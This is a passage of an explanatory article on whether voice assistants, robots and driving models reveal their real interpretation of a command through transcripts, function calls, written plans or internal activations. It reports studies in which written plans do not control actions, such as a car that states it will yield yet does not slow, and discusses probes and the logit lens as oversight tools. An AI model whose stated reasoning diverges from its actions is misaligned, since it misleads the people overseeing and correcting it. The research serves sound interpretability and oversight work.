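| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% |

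Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio made many mistakes even without a misleading transcript, so poor audio recognition probably explains part of their results. It explains much less of Gemini's results. Unlike the intent classifiers discussed earlier, which relied on words that were usually enough to give the right answer, these models followed incorrect text even after a warning that it might be wrong.

To check whether models are simply bad at following such warnings, Billa replaced the sound with a transcript from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and gave Gemini and GPT-4o two conflicting texts with the same kind of warning. Gemini followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.9%.

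This comparison favours the cascade because it left out the 6.7% of recordings in which Whisper got the key detail wrong. But even if Gemini had followed the text in all of those, it would still have followed it in more than 10% of the others. So the difference is real, and Billa concludes that these models are worse at weighing sound against text than text against text.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often Gemini followed the text. In English and Japanese tests, calling the transcript "deliberately corrupted" lowered the share of answers that followed the text from 19.0% to 3.8%, while telling the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised the share to 33.0%. Billa suggests that writing out a transcript makes the model rely more on text. The model may also have copied the wrong detail into its own transcription. If so, a second-pass transcript that draws on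 the whole conversation could pick up earlier mistakes in the same way.

Another experiment with Ultravox suggests that the conflict is resolved in the language model. Training only the part that prepares the sound for the language model raised the share of answers that followed the text from 49% to 76%, while training the language model itself lowered it to 26%. Neither is a good fix, because accuracy when answering from sound alone fell from 80% to about 55% in both versions.

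Billa did the study partly because a user might correct a misunderstanding aloud while the conversation history still contains the mistake. That matches the policy number call, although one log isn't enough to establish the cause. The four models are also old. OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-2 in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), and newer models may handle such conflicts better. The tests measured choices between two answers, so they don't show how often a voice agent would take the wrong action in a real conversation.

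### Scoring a system that leaves no record of what it heard

Comparing cascades with native audio models requires choosing a reference to check each system's behaviour against. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) used software to simulate callers who talked to voice agents about tasks such as rebooking a flight. It tested seven cascades, three speech-to-speech systems and two hybrids, in which a model takes in sound but writes text for a separate speech synthesiser.

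One of their scores, which they call "faithfulness", measures whether the agent stuck to its instructions, the company's policies, the results of its function calls and what the user said. This is a different sense of "faithful" from the one used so far. The judge is a language model. For a cascade, it reads the transcript that the agent's language model read. A speech-to-speech system has no such transcript, so the judge uses the text that the simulated caller was meant to say. Software transcribes the agent's own speech afterwards so that the judge can read that too.

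The same mistake can therefore get different scores. Suppose the caller says "X007", and a cascade and a speech-to-speech system both look up "AG007". The cascade loses no marks, because its recogniser wrote "AG007" and its language model used that transcript. The speech-to-speech system does lose marks, because it had to recognise the code from the audio itself. Bogavelli and colleagues chose this rule deliberately. Both agents would still fail a separate test of task completion if the mistake led to the wrong final entry in the database.

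The method works because the researchers know what the caller intended to say. An auditor of a real call doesn't have the intended text and would have to listen to the recording or ask the caller. Even simulated callers need checking. In a check of four systems, the software had to rerun 12% of the conversations because of caller errors, and in nearly all of these the caller had strayed from its assigned goal.

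The results also show that a cascade's transcript can help engineers find faults. Across the seven cascades, those that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. With only seven systems, other differences between them may have contributed. But when a single call fails, an engineer can compare the recording with the transcript to see whether the recogniser made the mistake. In a speech-to-speech system, she can see the wrong code in a function call but not whether the model misheard it or mixed it up later.

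### What a readable transcript costs

A plain transcript leaves out tone, the speaker's identity and all sounds other than speech, such as the phone chiming when a user says "mute that sound". A recogniser can label some of these, such as the speaker, but only those its designers planned for.

How much this matters depends on the task. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings, including questions about emotions and speakers. A cascade, in which a small language model answered from Whisper's transcripts, scored 60.0%. That was better than five of the six native audio models, which scored between 49% and 53%, but worse than the sixth, Qwen3-Omni, which scored 74.4%. The cascade's language model scored 41.0% without audio or transcripts, so part of the cascade's success came from guessing.

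The evidence on difficult listening conditions is mixed. Billa, in the paper with the misheard "mountie", found that cascades built on Whisper coped with noise much better than the native models tested. In EVA-Bench, however, a French accent combined with coffee shop noise lowered the cascades' task completion by 19 points on average, compared with less than five for the speech-to-speech systems. The two papers tested different models on different tasks, and EVA-Bench used only one accented voice, so neither result settles which design is generally more robust.

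A transcript that the language model must use is valuable for a policy number, because the user can check it letter by letter and it contains nearly everything that matters. But a transcript of "put that there" doesn't show what "that" and "there" refer to, which is what most needs checking.

Native audio models also produce text, but this text concerns their output. By default, Realtime models return speech with a transcript of what they said. Bogavelli and colleagues note that speech-to-speech systems may write text for function calls alongside or before their speech. If the insurance agent could file claims, it might write:

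```
file_claim(policy_number="EG007-PX75")
```

The number in the function call, not the transcript of the caller's words, would determine which policy the claim goes to. A developer who wants callers to catch mistakes should therefore show them that number before filing the claim. In OpenAI's log, the caller noticed the mistake because the assistant read the number back, although the correction then failed.

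Even if the model reads the number aloud, it could write a different one in the function call. A function call also leaves out most of the reasons behind it. If a model cancelled an order partly because the caller sounded angry, the function call might contain only the order number, so neither the caller nor an auditor would see that tone had played a part.

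## Does a robot's written plan show what drives its action?

The insurance agent's function call at least determines which policy a claim goes to. In many household robots, though, a single neural network turns the camera images and the instruction directly into arm movements, so no form or program records which cup the robot is about to pick up. Some of these networks write a plan in ordinary words before the robot moves. A user could read that plan as the robot's interpretation of her command, but this helps her only if the plan affects what the arm does.

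### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a network that maps images and an instruction to a robot's movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three parts. The first encodes the images, the words and often the positions of the robot's joints. The second, now usually built on a vision-language model, combines these inputs to determine what the robot should do. The third produces the motor commands as numbers. Some models choose each number from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses its next word, while others generate continuous values, which give smoother motion.

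Embodied chain of thought adds a written stage before a robot moves. In the original 2024 version, ECoT, the model rephrases the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, names the next move and lists the visible objects, then produces an action (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, *Fast ECoT*, 2025).

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, give an example from a model called DeepThinkVLA. The user's command is "turn on the stove", and the robot is a simulated arm at a table. Paraphrased, one round looks like this:

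```
input:      camera images + "turn on the stove"
plan:       The stove is on the table, at the right. Its knob has to turn.
            The arm is near the stove. Next: turn the knob.
movement:   10 small steps, each with 7 numbers
            (3 for position, 3 for rotation, 1 for the gripper)
then:       new images, new plan
```

If such a model received the command "put that on the coffee table", a person would naturally read the plan to check whether the model took "that" to mean the blue cup. But the part that produces the movements also has access to the images and the original instruction, so it could find the stove, or choose a cup, without using the plan.

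### The overwriting test

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal test for this. They treat the plan as a chain of steps *z₁* to *zₙ* between the observation *o* and the action *a*. Their own model drives a car and writes three steps: a description of the scene, a reason for the next manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre itself, such as "lane keeping". The plan is mechanistically faithful if the following holds for every step *zₖ* and every text *z′ₖ* that could replace it:

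*p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁…zₖ₋₁)* = average of *p(a | zₙ)* over the later steps *zₖ₊₁…zₙ* that the model writes after *z′ₖ*

The "do" means that someone overwrites the step instead of letting the model write it. The left side is the probability of each action after that change, with the observation and the earlier steps unchanged. The right side is the probability of each action if it depends only on the new text and what follows from it. The observation doesn't appear on the right side, so it must not influence the action by any other path. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to plan a right turn, even if the camera image suggested driving straight.

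This requirement is too strict for a robot arm if taken literally. The last line of a plan might be "pick up the blue cup", which doesn't include the cup's location, so the arm has to use the camera image while it reaches. A more reasonable requirement for a household robot is that the plan determines which object it takes and what the robot does with it, while the images only guide the movement.

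### Why agreement between plan and action is not enough

Overwriting plans takes controlled experiments, and it is hard to train a model on the results directly. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a substitute that needs only the finished plan and action. It checks five pairs for agreement:

*consistency* = *R(o, z₁)* × *R(z₁, z₂)* × *R(z₂, z₃)* × *R(z₃, a)* × *R(z₂, a)*

Each *R* is 1 if the two items it compares agree and 0 if they don't, so a single disagreement makes the whole product zero. The first *R* compares the scene description with the image, and the last compares the car's path with the stated reason.

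Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful model would always score 1, so a score of 0 shows that the plan is unfaithful. A score of 1 doesn't prove that the plan is faithful, since the plan and the action may agree only because both respond to the same image, just as the outline on the kitchen robot's screen matched the arm's choice without controlling it.

The claim that a faithful model always scores 1 also assumes that the model uses words in their normal sense. A car that turned left whenever its plan was "turn right" would satisfy the formula, because its action depends only on the plan, but it would fail the consistency check. An overwriting test therefore has to show that the action changes to match the new plan.

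### Training a car to agree with its plan

Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether better driving comes with better plans. They compared two training stages of a model from the Alpamayo family on 200 driving samples. The model first learned from annotated demonstrations, then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the written responses from the two stages differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene.

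Better reasoning was only weakly linked to better driving. The second stage improved the car's sideways position most reliably when the reasoning also improved, but the paths often improved even when the reasoning was equally poor at both stages or got worse. This suggests that the model can learn to drive better without relying on its written reasoning, although the comparison did not involve overwriting any plans.

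The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, to detect disagreements using labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 sample plans, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87%. The researchers used its scores as a reward when training a driving model, along with a reward for staying close to the path an expert had driven. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany that were not used to train the model.

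| Training | Plans that passed all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus reward for path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus reward from a general model judging the reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Plus rewards for path and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The paper reports these results as 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness, but they are percentage-point gains in consistency, which the paper says doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standard for consistency.

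In a further test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes, and Gemini judged whether the plan and the path each responded. The Pinocchio-trained model got both right and properly connected in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Those percentages represent only five scenes and three scenes, a difference the paper describes as 1.6 times as responsive.

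Scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its plan in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted to a hazard that its plan hadn't dealt with properly, so information probably reached the action without going through the plan. This test changed the image and let the model write its own plan, so it can't show how the plan affects the action.

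Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, changed the written plan of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow, but the model planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with a plan that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed down. They also built TRUST, which predicts from the images and a half-written plan whether the finished plan will be correct, and steers the choice of words if it probably won't be. On 300 difficult clips, TRUST reduced the share with collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%.

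Alpamayo's plans influence its driving, but not reliably. In one of Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. This evidence all comes from driving, where the model follows a route and doesn't have to work out what a user meant by a command.

### Overwriting the plans of a household robot

Trinh and colleagues ran an overwriting test on DeepThinkVLA with ten household commands in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can't identify the requested one from the images alone. They replaced object names in the instruction, the plan or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each condition and counted how often the robot completed the original command.

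| Instruction | Plan | Completed the original command |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct plan inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that the plan affects what the robot does. The robot got the same wrong instruction and started from the same scenes, but inserting a correct plan raised its success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks.

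The plan did not decide the task alone either. If it had, the last row would be close to the first, but it is 38 points lower. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Some of the gap may come from confusion between two conflicting texts, or from the way they inserted the plan. In the second row, the robot completed the user's command about three times out of four even though its plan named the wrong object. But many of those objects weren't in the scene, so the robot couldn't have followed the plan. A plan that named a different object on the table might make the robot fail more often.

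Karnik and colleagues' results with the same model were much less encouraging, because correcting its plans barely changed how often it completed tasks. They used TRUST to correct the plans during 1,509 attempts at a harder version of the LIBERO tasks. The success rate was 78.3%, compared with 78.9% without the corrections. In separate tests on recorded plans, TRUST had raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%.

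They also compared the uncorrected plans with what the gripper did next. When a plan included an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because a robot that writes "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still on the way has no reason to close its fingers yet. Such a delay is less likely to explain the opposite movements.

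In a smaller test of 100 attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own plans, 89% with correct plans, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no plan. These differences could be due to chance. The gripper's commands changed in about a fifth of the edited rounds, but about as much for gibberish as for meaningful edits. The text affected the robot's action, but the action didn't follow its meaning, as in the example of the car that turns the wrong way.

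The two papers are compatible if the plan matters mainly when it contains something the robot can't get elsewhere. In Trinh and colleagues' last condition, only the plan named the right task. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, and the images usually show whether the gripper is holding a bowl. This explanation also fits Trinh and colleagues' results on the three other groups of LIBERO tasks. The scene shows more of the goal in those tasks, and replacing the object names in the plan lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points.

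The written plan might matter more for a command like "put that on the coffee table", because the command doesn't name the cup. But the camera may show the user pointing at the cup, so the robot could still move without relying on the plan. None of these experiments included a pointing user.

Correcting the written plan has worked in at least one model, ECoT. Trinh and colleagues report that its success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when its developers rewrote its plans using human feedback. A user of DeepThinkVLA who corrected a line about the gripper might see no effect, and users can't tell from the form of a plan whether correcting it would change what the robot does.

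### When the plan runs behind the arm

Writing the plan takes time, and ECoT needed about five seconds per movement step on the graphics card that Duan and colleagues used. Their system, Fast ECoT, reuses text from the previous step and writes the parts of the plan in parallel. This is possible because the plan changes slowly, with only 8.4% of the high-level planning text changing from one step to the next on average. An asynchronous version also lets the arm move using the latest stored plan while the model updates the text, which reduced the time per step to about 0.7 seconds.

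To find out whether the action still depended on the plan, Duan and colleagues interrupted the model after *i* parts of the plan and made it act immediately. They then compared that action, *Aᵢ*, with the action *A* it produced after the full plan:

*action faithfulness at step i* = sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in *Aᵢ* and *A*

Suppose the full plan leads to a movement of 2 cm to the right, 0 cm forward and 1 cm down, written as (2, 0, −1). If the interrupted model produces (1, 0, 1), the differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the score is 3. A high score means the missing text would have changed the movement.

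Fast ECoT scored about as high as ECoT for most parts of the plan. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, probably because its text and movements are less closely synchronized. Duan and colleagues show this only in a graph, without giving the numbers. Scores were also notably low when the model acted without writing any plan, meaning its action was close to the one it would have chosen after the full plan. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training, in which it learned to act without reasoning.

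This measure removes text without replacing it, so it can't show that the action follows from the text's meaning. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, gibberish also changed the gripper's commands. A robot that needs some text in that position but doesn't use its meaning could still score high.

In 180 trials on a real arm, the asynchronous version nevertheless succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 64% for ECoT, and was more than seven times as fast. A manufacturer would have good reason to prefer it, even though its plans probably reveal less about its movements. An auditor would also have to know which version of the plan each movement used. If the log stores only the newest text, it may contain a plan that the model finished after the arm had moved.

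### Selecting movements that match the plan

A robot can write a correct plan and then make the wrong movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to "Put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket". The robot correctly writes that it now has to pick up the soup, then picks up the cream cheese. On tasks like those in the model's smallest training set, its plans were always correct, so its failures there came from the movements.

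Their remedy, SEAL, works while the robot is running:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how the scene would look after each one.
4. GPT-4o compares each predicted image with the plan and marks it as a match or not.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that matches.

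SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the robot had to combine skills in new ways, such as putting a new pair of objects in the basket, SEAL did up to 15% better than earlier methods. Its success rate fell to 45% when the camera position and background changed, still well above the alternatives.

Choosing among ten candidates took 347 milliseconds. The need for a simulator is a bigger limitation than this delay. The experiments took place in simulation, so SEAL could use exact copies of the robot's world. A real kitchen would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the room, and either would have errors. GPT-4o can also misjudge a match, especially when something blocks the view, and SEAL can't help if none of the ten candidates is right.

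This method lets the plan affect the action even if the network itself doesn't use it, which gives the plan some of the control that records in hand-built systems had by design. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o should reject the candidate sequences that pick up the soup, and the robot would pick up the butter if any candidate did.

Like the automatic checks on forms and programs, SEAL can't detect a misread command. If the user asked for the blue cup but the plan names the white one, SEAL will even filter out any action sequence that would have picked up the blue cup by chance.

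Another approach revises the plan instead of filtering the movements. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) criticises written reasoning that is only a one-off commentary on the scene and the action. Its model describes its intended actions in words, reasons about their consequences and revises them before computing a path. That could improve the action, but the final path would still need the same overwriting test.

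### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers doubt that words are the right medium for a robot's reasoning. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that a line such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many movements and does little to specify the one the robot needs now. Exact shapes and positions are also hard to put into words.

The model reasons in vectors. Before each block of 16 actions, it produces up to two "thoughts", compresses each to 128 numbers, and uses those numbers to generate the whole block. During training, a second copy of the model, whose settings are a running average of the first copy's, also has to predict the right actions from the same numbers. This is meant to stop the first copy from developing a code that only it can use.

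On a version of LIBERO that changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task, the model averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π₀.₅, a strong existing model. The gains were largest when objects moved (from 26.8% to 39.3%) and when the task changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%). The model also beat π₀.₅ on seven of eight tasks with real robots. Removing the thoughts lowered success when positions or tasks changed, so they seem to contribute. But the experiments didn't include a version of the same model that reasoned in words, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from using vectors rather than words.

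The model never turns its thoughts into words, and the paper shows them only as points on a graph, made by reducing many numbers to a few dimensions. In one example, a robot waited to pick up green socks while a person threw other objects into view. The point stayed in roughly the same place until the green socks appeared, then jumped to a different region. A researcher who knows what was in the scene can make sense of this, but a user can't tell from a point's position which cup the robot has chosen.

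Wu, Matsushima and Ota call their model's thoughts "verifiable", by which they mean that another copy of the model can use them to act well. This tests whether the thoughts are useful to a machine, but both copies could choose the white cup when the user meant the blue one.

An engineer could still overwrite the vectors and see what the arm does. This test, called activation patching, might show that the vectors reflect what drives the action more faithfully than a written plan does, but they would be much harder to check. A developer could add a second model to translate them into words for the user, but the translation would be a new inference, like the second transcript of the policy number, and could read "blue cup" while the arm reached for the white one.

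## Can the interpretation be read from the model's internal activations?

The robot that reasoned in vectors didn't write out its reasoning, but models that write plans or transcripts also compute them from numbers, called activations. At each layer, the model computes a list of activations, or state, for every position in its input. A position might hold a word or a fraction of a second of sound. In the native audio model Qwen3-Omni, each state has 2,048 numbers.

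Researchers have tools that turn a model's internal states into something readable, and the results can support three different claims. Suppose an engineer examines the household robot after the cup command and finds "blue cup" in one of its states. This shows only that the concept is present. The camera sees both cups, so she would probably find "white cup" too. If changing that part of the state changes which cup the robot takes, the robot uses the concept. The third claim is that the user meant the blue cup, and the engineer needs evidence from outside the model to establish it.

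### Three tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for the kitchen, the engineer would record the robot's states during many commands for which she knows the intended cup. She would then fit the weights *w* and the number *b* in a formula such as:

*probability of the blue cup* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the state, and *w* · *h* is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a weight. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 1.5, the probability is 0.82. A probe that works on new commands shows that the states contain the information, but the robot may not use it. The engineer can also use the probe only for the question that the labelled examples cover.

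The logit lens needs no training. A language model normally produces words by comparing the state in its last layer with a stored list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer:

*probabilities of all tokens* = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*))

*W* contains the stored lists, and "norm" rescales the state as the model does before its final step. The top-ranked tokens show roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The reading is rough because models don't normally learn to produce words from their middle layers. The tuned lens, which *LLM Microscope* (2025) also describes, adds a trained correction for each layer.

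Activation patching tests whether the model uses a state. The engineer might run a model once with a recording of a lion and once with silence. She then repeats the silent run, but copies in one state from the run with the lion:

*effect* = *score with the copied state* − *score without it*

If patching raises the probability of the answer "lion" from 0.1 to 0.8, its effect is 0.7. Overwriting a robot's written plan follows the same logic. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each layer and position needs its own run. A model with 48 layers and 40 positions of sound would therefore need 1,920 runs. The result also depends on the chosen inputs and score, so *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats earlier researchers' warning that patching shows a contribution under one set-up but doesn't explain the model's whole method.

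### Finding the user's words

The simplest thing to look for in the activations is what the user said. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examined models that had learned to continue sequences mixing speech and text but had not been trained to transcribe. In the best model, the logit lens ranked the spoken word among its top ten tokens for about 62% of words in short test sentences, and a probe did so for more than 80%. Equally common words that nobody had spoken appeared in the top ten much less often.

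In these figures, a word counts as found if it was among the top ten candidates at even one layer and position within the word. The researchers knew which word to look for, but someone who didn't would have to sort through ten candidates at every layer and position, and usually only a few positions would include the right one.

Billa tested whether such text can replace the sound. Billa extracted text from a late layer of the speech model Ultravox, gave it to a separate copy of the language model inside Ultravox, and compared the copy's answers with Ultravox's. Agreement was 0.94 for sorting news items by topic but only 0.14 for judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

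Only about a third of the tokens in the text appeared in the correct transcript. In one example, the text read "the House of Commons in July", although the speaker said the date was April 27th 1992. A few keywords reveal a topic, so an overseer could learn from this text that a call was about parliament. They shouldn't rely on it for a date or a policy number, or for an opinion, because losing the word "not" can reverse its meaning.

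### Sound and meaning in speech recognisers

A speech recogniser such as Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a language model. They found that sound and meaning aren't neatly divided between the encoder and the decoder.

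Their probes found acoustic information mainly in the encoder's later layers. A probe on layer 25 of 32 identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio directly. Another probe, on layer 27, distinguished clean recordings from more difficult ones 90% of the time. The encoder also contained information about meaning. Probes could distinguish pairs of categories, such as fruits and clothing, with some success from about layer 18, and their average accuracy was 85.6% in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

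This mixture contributes to errors. Glazer and colleagues created 700 recordings in which an unexpected word sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Replacing the activations of individual encoder components with activations from white noise restored the word actually spoken in 85% of Whisper's errors and 68% of Qwen2-Audio's.

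The encoder was therefore already favouring "rice", so a language model that uses its states may receive a biased version of the sound. The researchers tried many components, so the percentages don't show that one fixed change would repair most such errors. Some other errors have a narrower source. When Whisper got stuck repeating itself, patching one component in layer 23 of the decoder stopped the repetition in 76% of cases.

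A reading from the wrong layer can also mislead. Glazer and colleagues passed states from the encoder's middle layers straight to the decoder to see what text it would produce. For a speaker who began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", although the complete system transcribed the sentence correctly. An overseer who saw only the text from layer 26 would have reported a misunderstanding that was absent from the output.

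### Reading Qwen3-Omni before it answers

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to read more than words from a model's activations. They applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni while it processed a sound clip followed by a written question with four possible answers. For each answer, they found its best rank among all 152,064 tokens at any position in the sound, across layers 17 to 38 of 48.

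Fan and colleagues took this range of layers from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who argued in July 2026 that the middle layers of language models hold a small set of concepts that can be put into words and that the models use for reasoning. That work covered text, code and images, and Fan's team wanted to know whether the same holds for sound.

The lens might produce "lion" because of the clip, or because it ranks some words above others whatever the clip. To find out which, Fan and colleagues kept the question and the four answers the same and changed only the sound. The table shows how often the right answer ranked highest of the four, and its typical rank among all tokens.

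| Sound | Right answer ranked best | Median rank among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The real clip | 40.0% | 2,297 |
| Another clip of the same kind | 32.2% | 5,040 |
| Silence | 21.8% | 26,241 |

With the real clip, the lens pointed to the right answer 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the sound clearly affects the lens's output. But for half the clips, more than 2,000 tokens ranked above the right answer, so someone scanning the top ten would not have seen it.

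In the paper's main example, the question was which president had been forced to resign, and the answer was Nixon. When the researchers asked the model to transcribe the clip, it produced only a meaningless fragment, and its description mentioned a president and politicians but no names. Yet in the model's internal states for the sound, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring positions, and so did "scandal", "president" and "Nixon".

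The sound came before the question, and states at earlier positions can't depend on later text, so the model had linked the clip to Nixon before it reached the question. That is impressive, but it shows what the model associated with the sound rather than how it answered. This suggests a more modest reading than Fan and colleagues' account of a hidden chain of reasoning from the scandal to the man. The clip may also have contained the word "Watergate", since a failed transcription doesn't rule that out. This was the only clip in which the readings at the sound's positions included the name in the answer.

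To check that the lens wasn't just finding common words, the researchers searched ten clips for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". The relevant concept appeared in 1% to 34% of the cells (combinations of a layer and a position) in the middle layers, and the unrelated words in 0.12%. The main exception was "trumpet" on a clip of a cracking whip, which sounds a little like brass.

The relevant concept was readable at only 4% to 30% of the positions in the sound. On a clip about the Kennedy assassination, it appeared at 5 of 34 positions. An overseer who picked a position at random would usually miss the concept. Across a larger set of clips, 38.5% of the top-ranked real words were Chinese even though the inputs were English, so overseers who don't read Chinese would also need a translation.

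The lens also shows concepts that the model later drops. On a clip of a skateboard, the Chinese word for "skiing" rose in the rankings for several layers and then faded. The lens shows wrong concepts as readily as right ones. In 73 cases where the model answered wrongly from a written description, the wrong concept typically became dominant about an eighth of the way through the layers.

### What a written description loses

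Those 73 cases come from a comparison in which Fan and colleagues gave the model each clip twice, once as sound and once as the model's own caption, with emotion left out. The model formed the concept "lion" from the sound of a roar and answered correctly, but it answered "wolf" when given the caption. In another clip, the sound led to "priest", while the caption had only "father".

The researchers found the speaker's correct role in 24 of 27 clips when the model had the sound and in 19 when it had the caption. They used clips where the two versions disagreed, which exaggerates the difference, but over 1,000 clips the model also answered 7.6 points better from the sound. The sound had no such advantage for spoken trivia questions, where tone adds nothing.

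### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

For the patching test, Fan and colleagues chose ten clips that the model got right with the sound and wrong without it. They copied states from the run with sound into the run without it, at the sound's positions:

- With states from the early layers, the right answer returned in all ten clips.
- With states from the middle layers, it returned in nine.
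- With states from roughly the last fifth of the layers, it returned in none, presumably because the rest of the input had already taken what it needed from the sound.

This is good evidence that the model uses information from the sound before the last layers, but weaker evidence that the readable words describe the information it uses. The researchers copied whole states, which contain everything the model has kept about the sound, including information the lens can't translate into words. To show that the concept "lion" caused the result, they would have had to change only that concept.

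The study has other limits. Fan and colleagues repeated the sound-swapping control on Qwen2.5-Omni with similar results, but that model belongs to the same family. They picked the individual examples by hand, and they took the words to look for from printed answers, which a real request doesn't come with. The logit lens is also cruder than the tool Gurnee and colleagues used. Finally, Qwen3-Omni is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each input through only some of its parts. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) warn that this design breaks an assumption behind their own lens readings.

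Peng and Nuchged's results show why it matters to distinguish the information present in a model's activations from the information it uses to answer. They tested four other audio models on sentences with the same words, spoken as a question or a statement or with different emotions. In seven of the 11 usable combinations of model and dataset, the right category was readable in the model's late layers, but its answers reflected the tone less well than when the researchers described the tone in words. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, answered "statement" for every clip, although a probe could perfectly separate its internal states for questions and statements.

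Suppose a user asks "You've sent it?" and the assistant takes this as confirmation that the message was sent. A probe might still correctly classify the sentence as a question, and an overseer who relied on the probe would wrongly think the assistant had understood.

The models' internal representation of tone also had some effect on their answers. When Peng and Nuchged copied in the internal state from a clip with the opposite emotion, the probabilities of the answers moved the expected way in all 16 tests on one dataset. Pushing one model's states towards "angry" raised the share of angry clips it recognised from 37% to 100%. But strong pushes of this kind also made models mislabel some clips of the other category, so they biased the answers rather than restoring the models' ability to tell the emotions apart.

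### Detecting that a command was misheard

An overseer may not need to know everything in a model's internal state if a probe can answer one useful question. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, an Apple study, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model will transcribe a recording correctly.

Asking the model to predict its own errors worked badly. The researchers added noise to recordings and asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcription would be error-free. Its answer was usually yes, often even for recordings in which it got many words wrong. Showing it one good and one bad example first helped only a little.

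They then trained a predictor on the encoder's states. For each pairing of a sentence with a background noise, they varied the noise volume to find where the model's errors began and where they passed 10% and 30% of the words. These three thresholds separate four classes: reliable, minor, moderate and severe. The predictor takes a weighted average of the states over the whole recording and passes it to a small classifier. The encoder stays unchanged.

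The scores below are macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The last column shows the best alternative, which for all three models used the probabilities the model assigned to its own output.

| Model | Similar recordings | New speech, noise and rooms | Best alternative on the new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% |
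| Phi-4-Multimodal | 87.0% | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| MOSS-Audio | 83.0% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The gain is modest for two of the models, but the predictor has a practical advantage. It gives its result before the language model has written anything, so the assistant can ask before it acts:

```
sound -> encoder -> predictor
                      reliable:                     continue with the command
                      minor, moderate or severe:    "Could you say that again?"
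```

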